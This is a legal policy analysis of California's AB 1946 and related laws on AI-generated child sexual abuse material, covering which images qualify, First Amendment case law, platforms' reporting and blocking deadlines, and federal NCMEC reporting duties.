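In 2024, California had already added AI-generated matter to the crime of sexually exploiting a child. This change in SB 1276 only brings the mandated reporters' definition, which listed films, photographs, videotapes and similar items, into line with that crime.

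It is unclear whether professionals must report a picture of a child who does not exist. The committee believed that the nature of the material triggers the duty to report, even if nobody can identify a victim. But according to the official digest, which CalMatters reproduces, the duty arises when a professional knows of or observes a child whom they know or reasonably suspect to be a victim. An entirely synthetic picture involves no such child, although a professional might reasonably suspect that its maker has also harmed a real child.

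SB 1276 may also affect platforms indirectly, because it expands a Penal Code definition used in the rule against knowingly facilitating commercial sexual exploitation. A plaintiff could argue that the rule now covers the sale of AI-generated images through a platform. The platform could reply that the rule still requires money or something else of value in connection with "a sexual act of a minor", and that a wholly synthetic image involves no such act.

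## Which images count, including AI-generated ones

Section 3273.65 of the Civil Code counts an image as CSAM if it is either "child pornography", a term from federal criminal law, or an intimate visual depiction of an identifiable minor. AI-generated images can fit either category. An image must show sexual conduct to count as child pornography, but the child need not be real. Nudity is enough for an intimate visual depiction, which must show a real, recognisable child.

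### Child pornography

The federal definition is in 18 U.S.C. 2256(8), which the Senate Judiciary Committee summarises in its analysis. The image must show "sexually explicit conduct" and meet one of three clauses:

- Clause A covers an image if a minor took part in the conduct when someone produced it.
- Clause B covers digital and computer-generated images that are, or are "indistinguishable from", images of a minor engaging in the conduct.
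- Clause C covers images that someone created or altered so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in it.

A minor is anyone under 18. "Sexually explicit conduct" includes actual and simulated sexual acts and the "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals, anus or pubic area. Nudity alone does not meet this definition. Courts decide whether an exhibition is lascivious by considering factors such as the pose, the setting and the focus of the picture.

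Clause B matters most for wholly AI-generated images, but it uses a stricter definition of sexual conduct than the other clauses. Also, an image is "indistinguishable" only if an ordinary viewer would conclude that it showed an actual minor, and the federal definition excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings.

Under AB 1946, child pornography also includes the obscene representations of child sexual abuse described in another federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1466A. LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), a copy of a federal appeals court's ruling on AI-generated images, explains that the statute covers "a visual depiction of any kind" that is obscene and shows a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, whether or not the minor exists.

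"Obscene" has a technical meaning here, from the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *Miller v. California*. A work is obscene only if it meets all three parts of a test:

- The average person, applying community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" (unhealthy or shameful) interest in sex.
- It shows sexual conduct, as the applicable law defines it, in a patently offensive way.
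- As a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

### Intimate images of identifiable minors

AB 1946's definition of "intimate visual depiction" covers three kinds of content: the uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or post-pubescent female nipple; the display or transfer of bodily sexual fluids; and sexually explicit conduct. A nude picture can qualify even if it is neither lascivious nor obscene.

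The person must be identifiable. AB 1946 takes this requirement from the TAKE IT DOWN Act, under which the person must appear at least in part and their face, likeness or another distinguishing characteristic, such as a birthmark, must be visible.

Digital forgeries count, but by definition they must pass for authentic pictures. Suppose a classmate makes a fake nude of a 14-year-old with an obvious seam at the neck, or leaves on a label that reads "made with AI". The platform could argue that the picture isn't a forgery because it fools nobody. The girl could point out that the definition of an intimate visual depiction includes the words "whether through a digital forgery or otherwise", and argue that even a crude fake depicts her "otherwise". A weakness of her argument is that the requirement that a forgery be convincing would have little effect if every crude fake counted anyway.

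### What changed when "obscene matter" went

Besides child pornography, AB 1394 covered obscene matter that showed a minor "personally engaging in, or personally simulating, sexual conduct". This second category added little, because it required obscenity as well as sexual conduct, and most images that met it were already child pornography. The word "personally" also made it hard to apply to faked images, because in *People v. Gerber* (2011) a California appeal court read similar wording in the Penal Code to require a real child to have actually taken part.

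The new category drops all of these requirements. Suppose a 15-year-old sends her boyfriend a nude picture of herself and he posts it after they break up. Under AB 1394, the platform had to block it only if it was lascivious enough to be child pornography or offensive enough to be obscene. Many such pictures are neither. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Action for Disclosure of Intimate Images* (2022) likewise notes that not all intimate images shared without consent are legally obscene. Under AB 1946, the picture qualifies if it shows one of the listed body parts and the girl is identifiable. A reviewer with 48 hours to act can answer those questions much more easily than a question about community standards.

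However, the new category is very broad, with no exception for family photographs, medical pictures or news. If a parent posts a picture of a recognisable toddler in the bath and the child's genitals are visible, the picture fits the wording of the definition. Any user in California could report it, and the platform would have to block it. The obscenity test kept such pictures out of the old second category, and the lasciviousness requirement normally keeps them out of the federal definition. Nobody in the Legislature seems to have wanted this result, and a court might find a way to avoid it, though little in the text would support a narrower reading.

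In one respect the new category is narrower. California's Penal Code defines "matter" to include writing and sound recordings, so the old category arguably covered some obscene stories and audio. The new one covers only visual depictions. (Section 3273.65 still defines "obscene matter", although the definition of CSAM no longer uses the term.)

### The puzzling reference to section 6851

The new category has a drafting problem. The statute says "intimate visual depiction of an identifiable individual" is used "as defined in Section 6851" of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, a 2022 federal law that lets people sue whoever disclosed their intimate images without consent. That section, *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, defines "intimate visual depiction" and "depicted individual". It uses "identifiable individual" several times but never defines it.

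On the most natural reading, then, AB 1946 refers to a definition that does not exist. It also does not need one, because it defines "identifiable individual" elsewhere in section 3273.65. The reference could instead apply to the whole phrase, including "intimate visual depiction", but then there would be two different definitions, the federal one and California's.

| | Section 6851 | AB 1946's own definitions |
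|---|---|---|
| Digital forgeries | Not mentioned | Expressly included |
| Sexually explicit conduct | Listed under bodily fluids, because of a drafting error | Listed separately |
| Images made in a public place | Restricted if the person voluntarily displayed the content or consented to the conduct | No special rule |
| What can identify the person | Face, likeness, another distinguishing characteristic, or information displayed with the image | Face, likeness or another distinguishing characteristic |

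The difference over digital forgeries matters most. If someone uses a "nudify" app on a real girl's school photograph, and the result shows nudity but no sexually explicit conduct, the picture falls outside the federal definition of child pornography. If AB 1946's own definitions apply, it is still an intimate image that the platform must block. If section 6851 applies instead, the platform can argue that the law covers only authentic pictures and that this one doesn't show the girl's real body. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a page that tracks the positions of members of Congress, likewise describes section 6851, enacted in 2022, as a right to sue over real intimate images.

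The platform would probably lose. AB 1946 defines "digital forgery" only for use in its definition of "intimate visual depiction", and it uses "intimate visual depiction" only to define CSAM and digital forgery. If section 6851 governed, neither definition would have any effect, and courts try to avoid readings that make parts of a statute pointless. AB 1946 also defines a "depicted individual" to include someone AI depicts as a minor. The Senate Judiciary Committee read the May version as extending the 2023 law to digital forgeries. The official digest of the final act, which GovBuddy reproduces, attaches the words "as defined" to "intimate visual depiction" without mentioning section 6851.

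A court might still use the federal section 6851 to help decide who is identifiable, which would matter if a picture hides a girl's face but the caption gives her name. She is identifiable under the federal definition of "depicted individual" because her name is "information displayed in connection with" the picture. Under AB 1946's own definition, she would have to make the harder argument that a name is a distinguishing characteristic.

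The U.S. Congress could remove most of the difficulty by amending section 6851, which AB 1946 refers to "as amended from time to time". The DEFIANCE Act, a pending bill, would add a definition of "identifiable individual" that covers intimate digital forgeries. Semblen notes that labeling an image as fake would not exempt it under the bill. The Senate passed the bill in January 2026, but it has stalled in the House, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee mentions another pending bill, HR 8516, that would correct the error about bodily fluids and extend the right to sue to AI-generated imagery.

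### Five images

The table applies the definition to five images that a user might report. It assumes that a court would use AB 1946's own definitions.

| Image | Is it CSAM? | Main clause |
|---|---|---|
| A photograph of real abuse that shows sexually explicit conduct | Yes | 18 U.S.C. 2256(8)(A) |
| A real child's clothed photograph that AI has altered to appear nude | Yes, if it is convincing and shows a listed body part | Section 3273.65(c)(2) |
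| A photorealistic image of a child who does not exist | Yes, if it shows sexually explicit conduct | 18 U.S.C. 2256(8)(B) |
| A drawing of an invented child | Only if it shows sexually explicit conduct and is obscene | 18 U.S.C. 1466A |
| An adult made to look like a child | Yes, if it shows sexually explicit conduct and would pass for a real minor | 18 U.S.C. 2256(8)(B) |

A photograph of real abuse is the simplest case. Clause A depends on the person's age when the image was made, so it still applies after the child has grown up. The intimate-image category is less carefully worded, because it refers to an individual "who is a minor" rather than one who was a minor when the image was made. Read literally, that could exclude a nude but not lascivious picture of a 14-year-old once she turns 18. The Legislature probably did not intend this, since one of the July amendments expressly lets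 people who have become adults sue on their own behalf.

The altered photograph can qualify in two ways. If it shows only nudity, it can qualify only under the intimate-image category. If it shows the child in sexually explicit conduct, it is also child pornography under clause C, and the question about section 6851 does not matter. An edit that puts the child in a bikini usually meets neither test.

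A photorealistic image of an invented child cannot be an intimate image under AB 1946, because it shows no identifiable individual. A nude image of such a child, without a lascivious exhibition or other sexual conduct, is therefore not CSAM. But a reviewer often cannot tell whether the child exists. AB 1946 requires only a "reasonable basis to believe" that the image is CSAM, and a realistic image may well provide one.

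A drawing of an invented child, however skilful, falls outside clause B, so only the obscenity statute could cover it. Prosecutors do use that statute for drawings. Officers found three anime images on an Arkansas man's computer, according to the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025). In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, his lawyers, Hall and Carpenter (2026), asked the Supreme Court to review his conviction over a hand-drawn cartoon that involved "no real or real looking person". A drawing of a real, recognisable child is harder to classify. Clause C and the words "or otherwise" in the definition of an intimate image might both cover it, but neither mentions drawings.

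The adult made to look like a child raises different questions depending on how someone made the image:

- If software makes a recognisable adult look 13 and the result shows only nudity, it is not an intimate image under AB 1946, because the person is not a minor.
- If the result shows sexually explicit conduct and would pass for a picture of a real minor, clause B applies.
- If the maker used a photograph of that adult as a child, clause C may apply too. The federal definition of "identifiable minor" includes people whose childhood images went into the picture.
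- If no software is involved and a young-looking adult simply performs in a film, clause B might still apply on its wording.

In the last case, federal criminal law lets a defendant avoid conviction by proving that everyone in the film was an adult. AB 1946 uses the federal definition but does not include this defence. A platform with proof of the performers' ages could reasonably say that it no longer has a basis to believe the film is CSAM, though this is not explicit in the statute.

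### Real children and the First Amendment

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to suppress speech, including pictures. *New York v. Ferber* (1982) is the main reason states can ban photographs of child sexual abuse. The defendant sold two films to an undercover police officer. New York's highest court threw out his conviction because the state's law was not limited to obscene material, and the Supreme Court reversed that decision.

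The Court gave several reasons, according to LAW.co's copy of the *Anderegg* opinion. States have an exceptionally strong interest in protecting children from sexual exploitation. The images permanently record the abuse, and each further copy adds to the harm. Sales give people a financial reason to produce more. Any value the images have is very small. The Court therefore treated images of real children as a separate category of unprotected speech, whether or not they are obscene.

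In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Supreme Court allowed states to punish people for possessing child pornography at home. This was an exception to *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protects the private possession of obscene material at home. The Court in *Osborne* repeated that nudity "without more" is protected expression, and it upheld Ohio's law only because the state's courts had limited it to lewd exhibitions and pictures with a graphic focus on the genitals. That part of the ruling is awkward for AB 1946, because its intimate-image category has no such limit.

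The photograph of real abuse is on firm ground under *Ferber*. The bath photograph is not, even though it shows a real child.

Altered photographs of real children have the next strongest legal basis for inclusion. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment protects them. It did not rule on them in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) because nobody had challenged clause C, but it remarked that they "implicate the interests of real children" and are closer to the images in *Ferber* than wholly invented pictures are.

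Federal appeals courts have since upheld convictions of people who put real minors' faces on adults' bodies in sexually explicit pictures. The Second Circuit in *United States v. Hotaling* (2011) and the Fifth Circuit in *United States v. Mecham* (2020) treated the images as unprotected speech. The Eighth Circuit in *United States v. Anderson* (2014) assumed that such an image might be protected, but found the government's interest in protecting the real child strong enough to justify the ban.

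AI makes these pictures easier to produce, but the injury to the child is the same. The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no court that had ruled directly on AI-generated sexual images of an identifiable child, and found it hard to imagine one ruling that the First Amendment protects them. That confidence seems justified for fakes that show sexually explicit conduct.

Those appeals court cases give less direct support for covering fakes that show only nudity, because they involved sexually explicit pictures. The state could defend this part of AB 1946 on privacy grounds instead. The highest courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota have upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent, even when the images are not obscene. A convincing fake nude of a recognisable 14-year-old does similar harm, so this part of the bill has a good chance of surviving a legal challenge.

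### Wholly generated images

*Free Speech Coalition* is the main obstacle to regulating images that involve no real child. A 1996 federal law had banned any image that "appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The Court struck down that ban because it covered images that were neither obscene nor made by abusing a child. The reasoning in *Ferber* did not apply because it was about protecting children exploited in production, and these images involved no real children.

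The government offered four other justifications, and the Court rejected each of them:

| The government's argument | The Court's answer |
|---|---|
| Abusers can use the images to seduce children | The government cannot ban material for adults because children might see it |
| The images encourage people to commit abuse | The government had shown only a remote connection with actual abuse |
| The images sustain the market for real ones | If the two were interchangeable, few producers would risk prosecution by abusing real children |
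| Prosecutors cannot tell the images from real ones | The government cannot suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech |

In 2003 Congress passed section 1466A, which is limited mainly to obscene images. It also replaced "appears to be" in clause B with "indistinguishable from". The Supreme Court has not ruled on the new clause B. It covers fewer images but still includes some that are not obscene and involve no real child, which was the central problem with the old version in 2002.

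*United States v. Anderegg*, decided by the Seventh Circuit on 25 August 2026, shows how much authority the 2002 decision still has. According to the government, Steven Anderegg installed the image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop, used it to make hundreds of realistic images of minors, and sent some of them to a minor on Instagram. Instagram's owner, Meta, reported the account to the CyberTipline in October 2023. Prosecutors conceded that the images did not depict any real child. They charged him under section 1466A, the obscenity statute, with producing, distributing and possessing the images and with sending them to a minor.

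The trial court dismissed the possession charge, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal on the government's appeal. It held that *Stanley* protected Anderegg's possession of obscene material at home, and that the *Osborne* exception did not apply because no real child was involved. The government argued that AI had made invented children almost impossible to tell from real ones. The judges had misgivings, but the Supreme Court had already rejected essentially the same argument, and a lower court cannot overrule it. The charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor remain.

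*Anderegg* is therefore less of a threat to AB 1946 than a headline about "legal" AI-generated abuse imagery might suggest. The right in *Stanley* covers private possession at home, not images on a social media platform, and the First Amendment does not protect the distribution of obscene material. The Seventh Circuit's decisions also do not bind courts in California. California has a strong legal basis for requiring a platform to remove an obscene photorealistic image of an invented child or an obscene drawing.

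The state's position is weak if a photorealistic image of an invented child is not obscene. Clause B covers the image, but *Free Speech Coalition* suggests that the First Amendment protects it. This may affect few images, because a realistic depiction of a child in sexually explicit conduct will often be obscene. But someone has to apply the three-part obscenity test to find out, and AB 1946 was supposed to spare reviewers that work.

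Two of the three judges in *Anderegg*, John Lee and Joshua Kolar, urged the Supreme Court to give more guidance in a suitable case. They pointed to an argument that was not available in this form in 2002. Researchers have found hundreds of images of real abuse in a major dataset used to train image generators. If developers or users want such images for training, demand for synthetic pictures could increase demand for real ones, which would make the reasoning of *Osborne* relevant again.

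The Senate Judiciary Committee's figures suggest that this concern is more than theoretical. Of the 1.5 million CyberTipline reports in 2025 with some connection to generative AI, more than 1.1 million concerned material that companies detected in training datasets. But the reports do not show that a particular generator learned from the material, or that anyone abused a child to supply it. Lee and Kolar thought the record in *Anderegg* was too thin to decide the point.

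An adult made to look like a child can be the hardest of the five cases for the state to defend. The state can rely on the decisions about altered images if the maker used a real childhood photograph, and on *Miller* if the result is obscene. Otherwise the image involves only an adult, and most sexual images of adults are protected. The Senate Judiciary Committee's confidence about adults who merely look young is hard to reconcile with *Free Speech Coalition*, where the Court objected that the 1996 ban could cover mainstream films in which adult actors play teenagers. The Legislature deleted "reasonably appears to be", but clause B raises much the same problem.

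## What happens after a user reports an image

As amended by AB 1946, section 3273.66 of the Civil Code sets out a platform's duties in order. Suppose two people report images to the same photo-sharing network at 9 a.m. on Monday 4 January 2027. A woman in Sacramento reports a photograph of real abuse that analysts identified years ago, so its hash is on the lists that platforms use. A 15-year-old in San Jose reports a convincing fake nude of a 14-year-old classmate, which someone made with AI over the weekend from the classmate's school photograph. The fake is not on any list yet.

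The same deadlines apply to both reports.

| Deadline | What the platform must do | Known photograph | New AI-altered picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 a.m., Wednesday 6 January (48 hours) | Block the image if it qualifies | Software can match the hash and block it within minutes | A person must review it, unless the platform blocks it without review |
| 9 a.m., Thursday 7 January (72 hours) | Confirm in writing what it has done | Hash matching: yes. Review by a person: no, because the platform has blocked it | Hash matching: yes, or no if the platform skipped it. Review by a person: yes |
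| Monday 11 January (7 days) | Send a final written determination | CSAM, blocked | CSAM, blocked, if the reviewer agrees with the report |
| Thursday 14 January (10 days) | Finish everything, if events beyond its control caused delay | Same | Same |

A platform has 48 hours to block a reported image, including nights and weekends. If a report arrives at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the deadline is 6 p.m. on Sunday.

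### Finding the reporting tool

The reporting tool must be "clear and conspicuous", "reasonably accessible" and free of "dark patterns". The Assembly's privacy committee gives the definitions of two of these terms, which AB 1946 borrows from other California laws. Text is clear and conspicuous if its size, type, colour or surrounding marks clearly call attention to it. A dark pattern is an interface with the substantial effect of "subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice".

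The definition of "clear and conspicuous" comes from a law on automatically renewing subscriptions, and it suits printed text better than a series of app screens. A large red link could satisfy it even if the link appeared only on the fifth screen. The ban on dark patterns helps with hard-to-reach links because it depends on an interface's effect, so a government lawyer may not have to prove that the designers meant to discourage reports. The long menus and vague labels that the Children's Advocacy Institute found in 2025 would be relevant evidence.

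AB 1946 still doesn't define "reasonably accessible", limit the number of steps or require platforms to tell users about their rights. In April, TechNet and its allies raised concerns about letting the Attorney General define "clear and conspicuous" by regulation. The enacted text doesn't give the Attorney General that power, so the courts will have to settle most disputes about design.

A "reporting user" is someone who uses the tool that section 3273.66 requires, and the 48-hour limit applies to reports made through that tool. If the San Jose student instead taps an ordinary "report nudity" option or emails customer support, the platform can argue that no deadline has started. The same problem arises when the tool breaks. The platform must restore it, but AB 1946 sets no deadline for the repair.

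### Who can report, and what the platform can ask

Any user who lives in California can report an image, wherever the child in it lives. The user must reasonably believe that the image is CSAM and that it is on the platform. Only a "natural person" counts as a reporting user, so a school cannot report in its own name, though a teacher can.

AB 1946 does not define "user" or specify how a platform should check where someone lives. A person who opens a public link without an account might not count as a user. The Senate Judiciary Committee's list of industry concerns includes a requirement that a "non-user" be able to report, but the text of AB 1946 mentions only users. According to TechNet, many platforms already let all their users report CSAM. For those platforms, the bigger change is probably the duty to act and reply on time.

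The platform must collect enough information to contact the user who reported the image. The user chooses the contact method, such as text message or email, and the platform cannot use dark patterns to influence the choice. AB 1946 dropped the 2023 ban on contact methods that the platform controls, so a user can now choose to receive the answer inside the app. A user who does so and later loses access to the account may never see the answer.

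A report must also contain "basic identifying information, such as an account identifier", that lets the platform find the image. The platform cannot require any specific item for locating it. The woman in Sacramento might paste a link, while the student in San Jose might give the account's name and describe the post. A platform would break this rule if its form rejected every report without a web address or required a copy of the picture to locate the post. Requiring a copy could also push the user into a crime, since saving or sending CSAM is often illegal.

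The ban applies only to information for finding the image. A platform can probably still ask whether the user lives in California, and it can certainly invite other details. In the San Jose case, those details could decide the outcome, because a reviewer who has never met the girl might not be able to tell whether she is 14 or 19, while her classmate knows her age.

AB 1946 has no rule for people who refuse to give contact details. The platform could not send them its replies, but its duties to review and block do not depend on those details. The law also doesn't prohibit the platform from telling the uploader who made the report. That could worry a 15-year-old who suspects the uploader is in her class.

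### When a person must look

The San Jose picture matches no known hash, so the platform needs a human to review it unless the platform has already blocked it. The Sacramento photograph matches a known hash, so software can handle the whole case.

Section 3273.66 sets no standards for the reviewer's training, location or time per case. Read literally, it requires a person to review the "report", not the image, so a reviewer who read the form without opening the image might satisfy the wording, though this would hardly serve the section's purpose.

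An AI classifier can sort the reports and recommend a decision. It cannot be the only check before a platform leaves an unmatched image up, but it can be the only check before the platform takes one down, because the review duty does not apply to blocked images. In April the Assembly's privacy committee described the duty as covering material that matches no known hash and "will not otherwise be blocked". The duty therefore protects the person who reports from an automated refusal. It does not protect the uploader from an automated removal. (Compulsory review also raises a Fourth Amendment question about criminal evidence.)

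Human review has no deadline of its own. The 72-hour confirmation must state whether a person has reviewed the report "as of the time of the confirmation", which suggests that the review can come later. But waiting is risky, because the platform must block an image within 48 hours if there is a reasonable basis to believe that it is CSAM, whether or not an employee has looked at it. If a reviewer first opens the San Jose picture on Friday morning and it is obviously CSAM, the platform is already two days late in blocking it.

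### Blocking the image and its copies

The platform must permanently block "the instance" that the user reported, then make reasonable efforts to find and block other copies on the platform. The search for copies has no deadline. Hash matching is the obvious way to find copies of both pictures, including the San Jose fake once the platform has identified it.

The duty covers "the same reported material", a phrase that AB 1946 does not define. Exact duplicates clearly count. Cropped or compressed copies should count too, because otherwise anyone could evade the rule with a screenshot, but a platform that matches only exact hashes would miss them. A different fake of the same student is new material and needs a new report. The duty applies only to the platform that received the report, so the student must report the picture separately to every other network where it appears.

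Private messages cause a further problem because "block" means removal from public view. If the student received the fake in an unencrypted message, the platform could argue that the picture is already "blocked" and that no person has to review it. Her report would then achieve almost nothing.

A court would probably reject this argument and require the platform to hide the picture from everyone in the conversation. The wording of the blocking duty and the drafting history both support that result. The successive versions on CalMatters show that the August amendments limited reports about direct messages to messages without end-to-end encryption. Legislators would have had little reason to narrow the rule if reports about direct messages had no effect.

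Blocking does not mean deleting. A platform can keep the file on its servers as long as users cannot see it.

### The confirmation and the final answer

By Thursday morning the platform must tell both users in writing what it has done, including whether it put the report through hash matching and whether a person reviewed it. If no one reviewed it because the platform had already blocked the image, the platform can give that as the reason.

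Hash matching is optional, so a platform can lawfully tell the user that it did none. If the image is still up, the user then knows that a person has to look at it. The user learns less if the platform says it did use hash matching, because it need not reveal whether it found a match.

A platform would sensibly give the date of its final answer instead of following the leftover schedule of regular updates. The cross-reference to "subparagraph (B)" for the duty of human review is also left over, though its intended meaning is clear enough. That subparagraph contained the duty in the May version, but now contains only the condition that the image is "not otherwise blocked".

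The final determination is due by Monday 11 January. It must give one of three answers:

- The image is CSAM, was on the platform, and the platform has blocked it.
- The image is not CSAM.
- The image is not on the platform.

The platform can reply before these deadlines. For the Sacramento photograph, it could probably send the confirmation and the final answer in one message on the first morning.

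Some ordinary cases do not fit any of the three answers. If a report is too vague for the platform to find the image, the closest answer is that the image is not on the platform, but the platform does not know that. The answers also don't cover doubt about whether an image is CSAM. A platform must block an image when it has a "reasonable basis to believe" that the image is CSAM, but it can give the first answer only if it has "determined" that it is. If the reviewer thinks the girl in the San Jose picture is probably 14 but cannot rule out 19, the platform should block the picture, but none of the answers describes its conclusion.

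The second answer, "not CSAM", can also mislead. If the platform decides that a picture shows an adult and removes it under its own nudity rules, the answer is correct, but the user may think the picture is still up. The platform can add an explanation, though the law does not require one.

AB 1946 gives users no right to appeal the platform's answer. A user can report the image again, but the deadlines for both replies run from when the material was "first reported", and the law does not specify by whom. If a second student reports the San Jose picture on Friday 8 January, a literal reading would make her confirmation due the day before she reported it. It makes more sense to count from each user's own first report, but then the platform may not have to answer the same user twice. The blocking deadline avoids this problem because it runs from the receipt of "a report".

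### Delays beyond the platform's control

The platform gets up to 10 days if circumstances beyond its reasonable control prevent it from acting on time. When the Senate Judiciary Committee discussed a similar exemption from civil penalties, it gave the example of an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud service. A shortage of reviewers after the New Year holiday would be a much weaker excuse, because the platform decides how many people to employ.

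Suppose the platform's cloud provider fails at 8 p.m. on Tuesday 5 January, and the platform realises at once that it will miss Wednesday's deadline. It must notify both users promptly, and no later than 8 p.m. on Thursday. It then has until Thursday 14 January to block the images and send its replies. The clause does not expressly shorten the extension if the cloud service recovers on Wednesday afternoon, so the platform could argue that it may leave the San Jose picture up for another week.

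The delay clause applies if the platform cannot complete all the steps from contacting the user to the final answer "within 48 hours". That period no longer makes sense because the platform has 72 hours to send the confirmation and seven days to give the final answer. The mismatch dates from August, when amendments removed the 48-hour limit on the whole process but added the same period to the delay clause.

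The literal wording can be too strict or too generous. If the platform blocks both images on time but the Tuesday outage delays its final answers until Friday, it would have to send a notice of delay because it missed the 48-hour mark, even though those answers are still three days early. If the outage instead starts on Sunday 10 January, the day before the final answers are due, the clause gives the platform no extra time because the outage did not prevent it from acting in the first 48 hours.

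The most sensible reading applies the clause to each step's own time limit, but a court would have to interpret the wording loosely to adopt it. The alternative, that every step is still due within 48 hours, is hard to defend because the Legislature deleted the sentence that imposed that rule. TechNet had warned in April of "confusion as to which timeframe is controlling". The August amendments removed some of that confusion but also created new confusion.

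### Mistaken and malicious reports

Section 3273.66 gives lawful images some protection because it requires a platform to block an image only if there is a reasonable basis to believe that it is CSAM. An accusation alone may not be enough. Suppose a 22-year-old woman posts a picture of herself in a swimsuit, and a former boyfriend reports it as CSAM out of spite. A reviewer should see that the picture shows neither nudity nor sexual conduct, so the platform can leave it up and tell the former boyfriend that it is not CSAM.

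AB 1946 also permits a platform to block every reported image without having anyone review it, and the required confirmation provides for images that nobody reviewed because the platform had blocked them. Platforms also have a financial incentive to remove images, because failing to block CSAM can lead to large penalties, while AB 1946 sets no penalty for removing a lawful picture.

The law also allows the platform to hide the picture temporarily while it decides, which would be fairer. But if the picture matches no known hash, the human review requirement applies again once the platform wants to restore it. The platform can therefore save a reviewer's time by leaving the picture down.

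Large networks probably won't block every reported image automatically, because groups of hostile users could then get almost any post they disliked removed. A small forum with two volunteer moderators might well do so. It would then have to tell the former boyfriend whether the swimsuit picture is CSAM, even though it had removed the picture without looking at it.

A platform that uses hash matching can also remove an innocent picture without anyone looking at it, either because a perceptual hash wrongly matched the picture or because someone added the wrong image to a list. Such errors should be rare, but AB 1946 gives the uploader no way to correct them.

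The chaptered text of AB 1946 on GovBuddy gives uploaders no procedural rights. The platform does not have to notify them, give reasons, hear an appeal or restore a picture that it removed by mistake. Only the person who reported the image gets the final determination. Users do not have to report under oath, and the bill has no penalty for false reports. The 2023 law limited the risk of misuse by accepting reports only from people who appeared in the material. TechNet warned that opening the tool to all users might have "unintended consequences" but did not name any.

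US copyright law gives uploaders more protection than AB 1946 does. They can contest a takedown with a counter-notice and sue someone who knowingly makes a false claim. Copying that system in full would be a mistake here, because an early warning could prompt an abuser to destroy evidence, and no platform should put a picture of a child's abuse back online during a dispute. These objections do not apply once a reviewer has concluded that the picture is lawful, but AB 1946 does not require the platform to restore it even then.

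The 22-year-old could use the platform's appeals process, if it has one. Suing the platform would be difficult because section 230(c) of Title 47, a federal law, protects a provider that voluntarily and in good faith restricts material it considers lewd or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. She could argue that a removal under pressure from a state law is not voluntary. The platform would reply that AB 1946 never required it to remove a lawful swimsuit picture, and the platform's argument is probably stronger.

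## Federal reports to NCMEC and how the state law relies on them

The platform's duties to the user end with its final answer, but it may also have to report the same image to NCMEC. The federal statute that requires these reports, 18 U.S.C. 2258A, covers many more companies than AB 1946 does and applies whether or not a user complains. AB 1946 refers to the federal statute once, in its rules on damages.

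### What section 2258A requires

The duty falls on a "provider", meaning a company that offers one of two kinds of service. An electronic communication service lets its users send or receive electronic communications. A remote computing service gives the public computer storage or processing over a network. Social networks, email services, encrypted messengers and cloud drives all qualify, and nonprofits are not exempt. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, filed 820 reports in 2025, according to the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). (This is a committee of the U.S. Congress, not the California committee that analysed AB 1946.)

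A provider must report "as soon as reasonably possible" once it has "actual knowledge" of facts that point to certain crimes. The statute sets no deadline in hours or days. The provider does not need proof, because the statute refers to an "apparent violation", but it has no duty to report facts that it only should have known.

The crimes fall into three groups:

- crimes that involve child pornography, such as producing, distributing or possessing it
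- sex trafficking of a minor
- persuading or coercing a minor into illegal sexual activity, which NCMEC calls online enticement

According to PolicyRisk's *§2258A Reporting Requirements of Providers* (2026), a provider may also report signs that someone is planning such a crime but is not required to.

Federal law requires a provider's report to NCMEC to include only the provider's contact details and the facts that point to a crime. Other information, such as the user's email and IP addresses, the time of the upload, the image and the surrounding conversation, is left to "the sole discretion of the provider". Congress added that wording in 2018, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*. A report can therefore comply with the law but contain too little for the police to use.

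Section 2258A does not require providers to monitor their users or to "search, screen, or scan" for these crimes, so companies that scan do so by choice. A legal duty to search could cause problems under the Fourth Amendment. The number of reports a company files in a year can range from very few, if it never scans, to a million, if it scans everything.

### The REPORT Act and a later change

Congress expanded the duty in the REPORT Act, which became law on 7 May 2024.

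| | Before the REPORT Act | Since the REPORT Act |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes that providers must report | Those involving child pornography | Also sex trafficking of minors and online enticement |
| Maximum fine for a first failure to report | $150,000 | $850,000, or $600,000 for a provider with fewer than 100 million monthly users |
| Maximum fine for a later failure | $300,000 | $1 million, or $850,000 for a provider below that size |
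| How long a provider must preserve what it reported | 90 days | 1 year |

The fines apply only to a provider that "knowingly and willfully" fails to report, so a provider that honestly misjudges a picture is not fined. Federal law also shields providers from most lawsuits over the reports they file under this duty, so a provider in doubt has good reason to report.

The provider must store the material securely during the year of preservation. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A* adds that the provider must follow a federal cybersecurity framework and may keep the material longer. This is compatible with AB 1946, which requires a platform to remove an image from view but not to delete it. A platform that deleted the Sacramento photograph immediately after reporting it would comply with the state law but violate the federal preservation requirement.

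After the REPORT Act added child sex trafficking to the list of crimes platforms must report, their reports of it rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), which gives these figures, attributes the increase directly to the act. Trafficking itself is unlikely to have grown twelvefold in two years, so companies had probably not been reporting most of what they saw.

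A defence spending law of 18 December 2025 made a smaller change, requiring NCMEC to include "all supplemental data included in the report" when it makes a report available to the police. The change does not require companies to send anything more.

### What NCMEC does with a report

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million images, videos and other files. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, staff first look for children in immediate danger, and they escalated more than 53,000 reports as urgent that year. They also try to work out where the crime happened so that they can send the report to the right police force. Only 9% of the reports concerned the United States, 77% concerned other countries, and 14% had no known origin.

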